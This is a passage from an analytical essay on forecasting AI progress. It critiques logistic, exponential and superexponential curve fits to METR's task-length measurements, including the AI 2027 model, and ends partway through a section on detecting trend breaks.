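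Dropping the long-run rate can lead to errors in the other direction, especially after a striking record. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra raised the January forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to a guess of over 100, although METR might not be able to measure it. Growth from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, and at that pace the record would have passed 80 hours in November, twice the actual figure. If the true task length of Opus 4.6 was 8 hours, which is well inside its interval, the same doubling time would have led to about 54 hours in November.

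## Choosing the curve: when growth is assumed to level off

Forecasters who expect growth to stop, not just slow down, usually fit a logistic curve and estimate its ceiling from past data. Logistic curves describe many finished processes well, including epidemics and the spread of new products. But fitting software returns a ceiling even when growth has not visibly slowed and the data contain almost no information about where it will stop.

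### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The logistic curve is the solution of the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the quantity, y′ is the speed at which it rises, k is the growth rate at the start and L is the ceiling. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate at any moment, k(1 − y/L). This is 99% of k when y has reached 1% of its ceiling, 90% at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% at half the ceiling. The halfway mark is the *turning point*, after which the yearly gains shrink.

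Every early measurement helps to estimate the initial growth rate k, but the ceiling L can be estimated only from how far the growth rate has fallen below k. While y is far below L, that fall is too small to distinguish from noise. For example, METR's interval for the long-run doubling time of AI task length is 162 to 223 days, which is wide enough to hide a 10% fall in the growth rate.

The table compares two logistic curves that both start with a growth rate of 1 a year and both equal 1 today.

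| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0185 | 0.0183 |
| −2 | 0.137 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 |

The past values differ by less than 1%, but after eight years one curve is almost eight times as high as the other.

Without noise, three values would be enough to find the ceiling, because the curve has only three unknowns: k, L and the date of the turning point. The next table shows how a small error can spoil the estimate. We take three consecutive yearly values from the curve with a ceiling of 100, change the last value by 1%, and solve for the ceiling.

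| Last value | Result if the data end at 1% of the ceiling | Result if the data end at half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% too low | 28 | 95 |
| Exact | 100 | 100 |
| 1% too high | No ceiling | 105 |

"No ceiling" means that the three values rise slightly faster than an exponential, so no logistic curve passes through them.

Another difficulty is that real processes need not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct their extreme case, exact exponential growth up to half the ceiling, by replacing 1 − y/L with a term that stays at 1 until that point and then falls to zero. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, half the lowest ceiling. Choosing a logistic curve because its ceiling can be calculated from early data does not solve this problem, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

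They give the spread of a new technology as an example. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if other people behave differently, sales to enthusiasts can't be used to predict how many others will buy. In their simulated epidemic with two groups of people, two quite different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then very different ones.

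### Turning points that follow the forecaster

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a contagion and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers during the outbreak. The estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the latest fit until the real turning point arrived. A forecaster following the outbreak would have concluded at almost every stage that growth was about to slow.

A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling, so if the turning point is today, the ceiling is twice today's value. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards that figure. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the limits on growth take effect early.

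Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes the same bias after making between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits over 22 years. Fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noise makes this worse. One reason may be the effect seen in the three-value example, where an error in one direction gives a ceiling that is much too low and an error in the other gives no ceiling. A forecaster looking for a ceiling will keep the low one. To compensate, Modis fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

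The ceiling can also be much too high. Levinson (2020), in *Logistic Curve Models of CO2 Accumulation*, fitted logistic curves to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, using only the data available at the start of each decade.

| Data up to | R-squared | Fitted ceiling (parts per million) | Actual level at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.01 | 331 | 316 |
| 1970 | 0.65 | 363 | 325 |
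| 1980 | 0.91 | 962 | 338 |
| 1990 | 0.96 | None | 354 |
| 2000 | 0.98 | 581 | 369 |
| 2010 | 0.99 | 573 | 389 |
| 2020 | 0.99 | 649 | 413 |

The concentration has since passed the first two ceilings. Every fit from 1980 on has an R-squared above 0.9, but the fitted ceiling went from 962 to none and then to 581. Refitting a curve at several past dates takes little work and reveals an unstable ceiling that a single fit would hide.

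### How much of the curve is enough

Modis and Alain Debecker used about 40,000 simulated fits to work out when a logistic fit can be trusted. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence.

This rule is hard to apply to a process that is still growing, because it assumes that the process is logistic and a forecaster must already know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. Sandberg and colleagues raise a similar objection to a rule from an early COVID-19 paper that forecasts become reliable once cases pass a third of their final number. The paper's estimate of the final number was far too low, so its forecasters would have thought cases had reached a third of the total long before they did.

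Measurements of AI task lengths also have errors well above 10%. Aigazine reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under 2 hours to over 20.

Modis thinks a forecaster should have good reasons for expecting logistic growth. The strongest is that some kind of population is multiplying while competing for a limited resource. Without such a population, he accepts a good fit to a large section of the S-curve, but a series that has only sped up does not provide one.

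### A turning point for AI in June 2025

The best-known logistic forecast of AI progress is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania posted in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to the task lengths of 15 leading AIs on METR's chart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted turning point was 6 June 2025, about five months before the last data point. METR had fitted the same type of curve to data up to early 2025 and found a turning point far in the future.

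The mean squared error, the average squared gap between curve and data, was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures make sense only if the gaps are measured in minutes, which gives typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. In hours, the misses would be longer than any task length in the data.

Fitting the curve by least squares in minutes makes the result depend almost entirely on the AIs released since late 2024. GPT-4's task length was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. A curve that is 20% off for GPT-5 misses by 27 minutes and adds about 750 to the sum of squares, while a curve that predicts zero for GPT-4 misses by 4 minutes and adds 16. The task lengths of the AIs released since late 2024 rose in roughly a straight line when plotted in minutes. A logistic curve is straightest around its turning point, so the best fit puts the turning point among those AIs.

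METR fits its line to the logarithm of task length, so a 20% error counts equally for every AI. Fitting by least squares in minutes instead assumes that a 30-minute error is as likely for GPT-4 as for GPT-5. The logarithm suits the data better, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is roughly proportional to their size.

The comparison of errors also favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising the error in minutes, while METR fitted its line by minimising the error in logs. The S-curve has three parameters and the exponential has two, and the test is *in-sample*, meaning that it scores the curves on the same points used to fit them.

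### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They split an AI's ability into the base model's ability and a contribution from *reasoning*, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Task length is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r counts only for models that reason. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

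Under this model, the exponential on METR's chart is a series of S-curves, with each new technology taking over as gains from the last one level off. Extending METR's line therefore assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving on schedule. Identifying this assumption is the strongest part of the paper, because forecasters can debate it, but the paper does not show that the next breakthrough will be late.

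The fit of the two-part model is weak evidence for it. Its squared error was 204, lower than METR's 340 but more than seven times that of the simple S-curve. Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for b and r, which gave an error of 2,875. Setting γ₂ to zero turns this version into METR's exponential, so it could not have done worse than METR's line if they had fitted it to minimise squared error. They fitted it to AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks instead, so much of the difference between these errors comes from how they fitted each curve.

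Ge and colleagues disclose most of these problems. They write that the error comparison is not fair and that validating the multiplication in the formula needs substantial work. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say their aim is to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they ask researchers to check later which models forecast best.

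### What later AIs scored

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point, which the simple S-curve placed at 6 June 2025. METR's task-length figures on either side of that date, listed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The curve therefore implied that task length would level off between three and four hours.

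Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, with a task length of 4 hours 49 minutes. The paper's data omit it. The interval around its task length contained the ceiling, so this point alone would not have refuted the curve, but including it would have raised the fitted ceiling.

Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a task length that it corrected in March to about 12 hours. Because of this result, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". However, METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI, and its interval began at about 5 hours. METR had also changed its task set by then, which made GPT-5's task length 55% longer. Raising the paper's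 ceiling by the same proportion would put it at five to six hours, close to the bottom of that interval.

November's measurements removed the doubt. The work-week tasks that Faisal reported are roughly ten times as long as the S-curve's ceiling.

The two-part model was harder to test, since its forecast diverges from METR's line only after 3 July 2026. It allows little more than one further doubling after its second turning point in June. By November the best AI's task length was already about twice what METR's long-run trend implied for the end of the year, and the two-part model's year-end forecast should have been lower still.

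The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a title that begins with *Position* and states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". In the preprint, this was a question. The abstract still places the turning point in the past, and now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Oil, birth rates and solar power

The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but it rose above that level in the late 2010s, when companies learned to extract oil from shale. World production kept growing, and forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak. Sandberg and colleagues point out that these forecasters had plenty of data and reasonably assumed that the amount of oil is finite. But the date of the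 peak depends on how much oil is worth extracting, which changes with technology and prices.

Forecasts of COVID-19 went wrong faster. A July 2020 paper predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, there had already been at least ten times as many infections.

Astral Codex Ten adds two cases from official bodies. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon level off, but the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency repeatedly projected in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* that the amount of solar power added each year would stop growing, and it kept rising. Both bodies projected a plateau too early, but they used different methods. The agency based its projections on assumptions about energy policy and costs, not on a fitted S-curve.

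We can't tell from a list of failures how often forecasts of a plateau fail, because nobody compiles the plateaus that happened when predicted. In the previous section's evidence on national incomes, however, unusually fast growth usually did slow down. The failures do show that knowing a limit exists helps little in predicting when a trend will reach it. Birth rates cannot fall for ever, but South Korea's may have stopped falling only in 2025, long after forecasters first projected that it would.

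### Ceilings that someone could calculate

Some trends do stop, as the air speed record did. It rose for decades as propellers gave way to turbojets and then to faster engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop the next one. Both predictions could have been made without fitting a curve to past records, and either could have warned someone extending the trend.

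In an epidemic, the limit depends on R₀, the number of people each infected person infects at the start. In the simplest model, the outbreak starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is two-thirds if R₀ is 3 and one-third if R₀ is 1.5. Early estimates of R₀ are uncertain, so the limit is too, but it can never be more than the whole population. Percentage test scores similarly can't exceed 100%, which is why the logit works for them.

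Knowing part of the mechanism can also help. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so the method would have given the right answer without any data.

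### When nobody knows the limit

For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten proposes *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its simplest form, the probability that a trend of age a ends within the next s years is s / (a + s). If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

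The chance depends on when the trend began. If it began in 2023, when growth in task length sped up, the chance is 40%.

The forecast also depends on whether the rule is applied to time or to the level of the series. Applied to time, it gives even odds of at least seven more years, which would be 23 doublings at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Applied to the level, it gives a best guess for the ceiling of twice today's value, which is one doubling. Sandberg and colleagues mention a reason to distrust the second version, which places today's value halfway up the curve. A logistic curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so halfway up is the least likely place to find it. The version based on time is better founded, but 23 doublings would multiply task length by about ten million, and it would be rash to expect that from the trend's age alone.

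### What would justify a levelling curve for AI

The most direct evidence that growth is levelling off would be a growth rate that falls as task length rises. On a logistic curve, the growth rate plotted against the level is a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose task length is growing at 3.4 doublings a year when it is 40 hours and at 2.5 when it is 80. The line through those points puts the ceiling at about 190 hours. If each growth rate has a standard error of 0.3, the ceiling could easily be anywhere from about 155 to 290 hours, which is still a usable forecast. This calculation isn't possible for the period since 2023, because growth has sped up as task length has risen.

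A levelling curve should also forecast data left out of the fit better than an exponential does. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four AI series and scored their forecasts for the following months. None of the eight levels off, so a logistic curve has not yet been tested this way. It would probably have lost, since three of the series had sped up and a straight line gave the best forecast of the fourth.

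Slower growth on another measure, such as the OpenAI staff work that Naam examined, is not enough to justify assuming a ceiling, because a longer doubling time would explain four months of slower growth equally well.

The best evidence for a levelling curve would be a limit of known size, as with air speed. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) discusses two candidates: researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs than developers can afford. Neither has visibly slowed progress so far. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns in its study of AI research at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.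 Davidson thinks that strong versions of the computing limit are now ruled out but that a weaker one could still take effect later. To turn that into a levelling curve, a forecaster would need to estimate when the shortage will begin and how much progress it will prevent.

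## Choosing the curve: when growth is assumed to speed up

Forecasters can also err by assuming that growth will be *superexponential*, meaning that its doubling time will keep getting shorter. The assumption has some support, since METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has fallen from about seven months to under four, and AI now does part of the work of developing better AI. Some superexponential curves reach infinity on a definite date, and that date can depend on a parameter that the data barely constrain.

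### Each doubling faster than the last

In the simplest superexponential curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds T / (1 − r), even for infinitely many doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9), the limit is 40 months, or 80 months if each takes 5% less. The table starts from a task length of one hour and a first doubling of four months.

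| Months later | Constant doubling time | 5% shorter each time | 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 124 hours | 415 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | about 3,200 hours | about 3.8 million hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is about 30% above the lowest, while METR's interval for a single AI often spans a factor of four. After three years, the highest forecast is more than 7,000 times the lowest.

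The time the curve takes to reach infinity, T / (1 − r), does not depend on the starting level. Even if the best AI could only do one-second tasks today, the curve would still reach infinity in 40 months. Nobody expects an infinite task length, and the formula must stop applying before then, but the curve passes every finite task length before that date.

Not all superexponential curves reach infinity at a finite date. If log y = a + bt + ct² with c above zero, each doubling is faster than the last, but y is finite on every date. A forecaster who expects growth to speed up still has to choose a curve, with little evidence to guide the choice.

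### Four curves through the same data

Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how little the measurements help in choosing a curve. Moss replaced METR's two steps with a single model of all the results. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model uses item-response theory. Each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random amount. AI ability follows one of four trends over time: a straight line (exponential growth in task length), a quadratic, a power law that can bend up or down, or an S-shape with a ceiling.

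All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average forecast dates for a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as a threshold for full automation of coding.

| Trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
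| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The S-shaped trend almost never reaches a length of one month or 125 years. Replacing the straight line with the quadratic moves the predicted date for reaching one month by 10 months and the date for 125 years by 31 months. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right. Moss also considers all the intervals too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

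Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Bayesian statistics starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it into a *posterior*. The posterior for the date of infinity was almost the same as the prior, so someone who expected it in 2030 before seeing METR's results would still expect it in about 2030 afterward.

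The power law did bend upwards, which is some evidence of acceleration. But Moss had used only METR's newer data, and a METR researcher replied that the results going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slight upward bend. Moss added the older results and again found little difference in fit. The extended data also showed a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve fitted well. A single switch from one steady growth rate to a faster one would produce such a kink without implying any further acceleration.

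Later AIs should separate the curves, but they are also the hardest to measure.

### What an 80% success rate means

Moss also argued that METR's task lengths at 80% success were about ten times too long. Such a length can mean either the *typical* length, at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or the *marginal* length, at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal length is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss calculated a typical length of 21 minutes and a marginal length of less than one minute.

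METR's staff agreed that the marginal length is the useful one but said that their method already comes close to it. Their curve for each AI uses every task of a given length, easy and hard, so variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's figure as the typical length. A statistician who works with METR found 80% lengths about twice as long as METR's with a similar Bayesian model. The statistician's best guess was that Moss had counted errors in guessed human times as real variation in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The two careful models gave results on opposite sides of METR's figure, so the tenfold claim is not established.

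The dispute matters less for someone who expects growth to speed up. On Moss's straight line, switching from the typical to the marginal length delays the predicted arrival of one-month tasks by 20 months. On the quadratic, the delay is 11 months because faster growth closes the same gap sooner.

### A hyperbola that fitted better

In August 2025, one forecaster fitted a hyperbola to METR's task lengths:

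H = C / (t* − t)^q

Here H is task length, t* is the date of infinity, and C and q are constants. This is another form of the curve with shrinking doubling times, with r = 2^(−1/q). Each doubling takes half as long as the last if q is 1, and about 21% less time than the last if q is 3. The hyperbola with q = 1 had a third of the exponential's average squared error, and higher values of q gave even lower errors. The fitted dates of infinity were early November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and mid-November 2026 for q = 3.

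Another forecaster checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by least squares on the task lengths and the exponential by least squares on their logarithms, then scored both on the task lengths, which favored the hyperbola. Ge and colleagues' comparison of an S-curve with METR's exponential had the same fault. When the second forecaster fitted both curves to the task lengths, the exponential's total error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The first forecaster accepted the correction and edited the post.

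All three dates have now passed, and the best AI's task length is about a work week. That rules out these fits but not superexponential growth in general. The second forecaster also tried a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially, but could hardly distinguish it from an exponential curve over the range of the data.

### The AI 2027 model

The most influential superexponential forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and of which the company can run 30 copies for every engineer it has.

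Their simpler model extends METR's trend at 80% success, starting from 15-minute tasks in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that take progressively longer. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland's central figure for the task length a superhuman coder must handle was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The table gives the time to reach each length, before any other adjustment.

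| Growth assumed | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the forecast date by 28 months if growth is exponential but by only eight if it is superexponential, because the superexponential curve goes to infinity at T / (1 − r) = 45 months and must cross both thresholds before then. Assuming superexponential growth makes the forecast much less sensitive to the threshold, its least certain input, so the forecast looks more robust than it is.

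The full model then adds time for AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027. A second model, which starts from a test of AI research skills and adds estimates for the remaining gaps, gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Lifland's overall median was 2030, because he expected that the models left something out.

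A computational physicist went through the code and published a long critique in June 2025, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. The first version of the model fixed the 10% with no uncertainty, although it largely determines the date. If the starting task length had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the superexponential curve would have reached ten years of work only about eight months later. The physicist also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They fitted almost equally well, but one reached infinity before 2030 and the other gave a task length of a few months in 2030.

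The model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research. It applied this speedup to every case, so even the "exponential" one was superexponential. Applied to past years, the formula implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. The physicist also found that a curve the team had shared widely as its prediction did not come from the model.

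The forecasters paid the physicist $500 for the corrections and agreed to fix the graph, but kept the superexponential curve. They argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, and that a model restricted to what the data can confirm would leave out most of what matters. This is a fair defence of including the possibility of superexponential growth, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 5%. They conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary. Lifland's revised medians were 2029 and 2030 for the two models.

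In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in how their code modeled AI speeding up research. When AI was halfway to a superhuman coder, the code sped research up about threefold instead of the intended 1.9 times. The error changed the median forecast by about nine months.

### Revisions and results

The replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), treats built-in superexponential growth and the effect of AI research as separate assumptions. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Most of the shift came from changes to the modelling rather than new evidence about AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the new model was still extremely sensitive to task length. The new model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight.

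The forecasts soon moved later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 by January 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required task length from three years to one.

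The scenario's near-term predictions were more accurate than the critique might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a model run that fits the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph.

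The match with the model run is weak evidence for the shape of its curve. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, a constant rate gives 2.2 doublings in the first ten months, and the superexponential curve gives 2.4, excluding any speedup from AI research. METR's measurements can't distinguish the two. In August 2026 the project moved away from task length as its main guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what task length corresponds to automated coding, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be.

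### When AI does AI research

Another argument for superexponential growth is that if AI helps to develop better AI, each improvement should make the next one come sooner. This argument does not depend on the fit, and a curve through past data will miss the speed-up if AI's contribution has only recently become large.

If each doubling of AI capability multiplies research effort by *a*, and each doubling requires *b* times as much effort as the last because researchers find the easy ideas first, then each doubling takes r = b / a times as long as the one before. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 1.8, r is 0.9, and if the first doubling takes four months, capability becomes infinite after 40 months. With *b* at 1.9, it takes 80 months. With *b* at 2.1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

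The condition is harder to meet because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and computing power is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 1.4. To keep r at 0.9 with *b* at 1.8, each doubling of capability would have to quadruple research labour.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate how much AI is already helping. It starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Cotra settles on a factor of about ten because ideas have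 become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The factor is squared because labour and computing power are assumed to be equally important. If labour counted for a third of research effort and computing power for two-thirds, the exponent would be three and the factor would be 8 to 27. The equal split gives a result that matches the staff's reports, which is some support for it, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

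In Cotra's "naive extrapolation", the acceleration compounds, which would bring superintelligence within a year. This is naive because ideas keep getting harder to find, so a tenfold gain in labour must keep growing just to hold progress at double speed, and must grow faster still for progress to accelerate.

### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days of METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, a date they reached in several ways. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

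| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential through the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only runs that match the current acceleration | February 2027 |

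The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so a forecast of 2027 or 2028 no longer depends on choosing a superexponential curve. But all three rely on recent data from very few companies, and partly on the impressions of those companies' staff.

The fourth method includes the feedback loop, but it deserves less weight than its precise date suggests. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of a speedup in progress as large as METR's estimate implied at under 4%. Discarding the other runs makes the model match the present, but the remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

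People who accept the mechanism still disagree about its strength. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%.

Measured task lengths will not soon show whether growth is speeding up. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, steady exponential growth gives about 400 hours a year later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the figure is about 580 hours. That difference is well within METR's usual margin of error, even though the second formula would by then be only two years from reaching infinity. Direct measurements of *a* and *b* would be more useful, such as how much faster researchers work with each new AI and how much more work each further improvement takes.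 The August update began this by estimating how much AI speeds up coding, but such estimates are rough. Among its sources, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times in April 2026, while a METR study with outside developers had measured 1.04 to 1.2 times, figures that METR considers too low.

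## Checking whether the trend has changed

A curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last represents acceleration as gradual. The trend may instead break, with its rate or level changing at one date. A forecaster who misses a break fits a single line to two different trends, and the error is usually largest at the end of the data, where the forecast begins.

### One line across two trends

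Suppose task length doubles every seven months for five years, then every four months for two years. A least-squares line through many evenly spaced points has a doubling time of 6.1 months, because five of the seven years come from the slow period. At the last point, the actual task length is 2.5 times the line's value, and a year later it is 5 times the line's value if the faster growth continues. R-squared is still 0.99, and the typical gap between the line and the points is about half a doubling. That is also the typical error in one of METR's measurements, so the chart would not look wrong.

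A change in level harms an extrapolation less than a change in rate, because the proportional error it causes does not grow. If a new training method adds one doubling at once and growth then continues at its old pace, the old trend line is too low by a factor of two on every later date.

At first, a one-time jump looks the same as a lasting change in the growth rate. If a metric doubles every seven months, a one-time gain of half a doubling makes the next seven months look like growth with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Forecasters repeatedly faced this ambiguity in 2025 and 2026.

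### Why tests find breaks late

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all n points, then separate lines to the points before and after the date. If S₁ is the sum of squared gaps for the single line and S₂ is the total for the two lines, the test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what two extra parameters would produce by chance. With 22 points, F exceeds about 3.6 only 5% of the time if there was no break.

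The table gives the chance that this test finds the change from seven months to four. It assumes one measurement every four months for seven years, with independent errors of half a doubling.

| Time since the break | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 52% |
| 16 months | 79% |
| 24 months | 98% |

With 15 points over the same seven years, the chance after 12 months is 39%. The total number of points matters less than the number after the break.

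Forecasters rarely know the date of a break in advance. A widely used 1998 method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron searches for the dates that give the best fit and tests how many breaks the data support. The best of many candidate dates often fits well by luck, so the test needs a higher threshold than it would for a known date. For a single break in a line, the usual large-sample threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. In the example, the higher threshold cuts the chance of finding the break after a year to roughly 30%. Searches also usually skip the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fits almost any two or three points closely. In a seven-year series, they therefore can't find a break in the latest year.

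Tests for a break can also give false alarms. A random walk with drift can stay above its old line for years with no change in its average growth, and Chow's test will often indicate a break in such data because it assumes independent errors. The test can also reject a single line when growth is speeding up smoothly, without a sudden break.

A simpler check is to fit a line to the older data and see whether later points fall near it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of software, fits METR's task lengths for AIs released before the coding-agent break and compares the forecast with later AIs. But it follows METR's rule of leaving out AIs with task lengths above 16 hours, where measurements are unreliable. This also removes the strongest AIs, which would show a recent change most clearly.

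### How far back to look

A forecaster who suspects a break can drop the old data. A long window biases the estimated growth rate towards the old trend, while a short one makes the estimate noisy. For the same example, with the break two years before the end of the data, the next table shows the error in forecasting the trend one year ahead.

| Window | Systematic error (doublings) | Random error (doublings) | Typical combined error |
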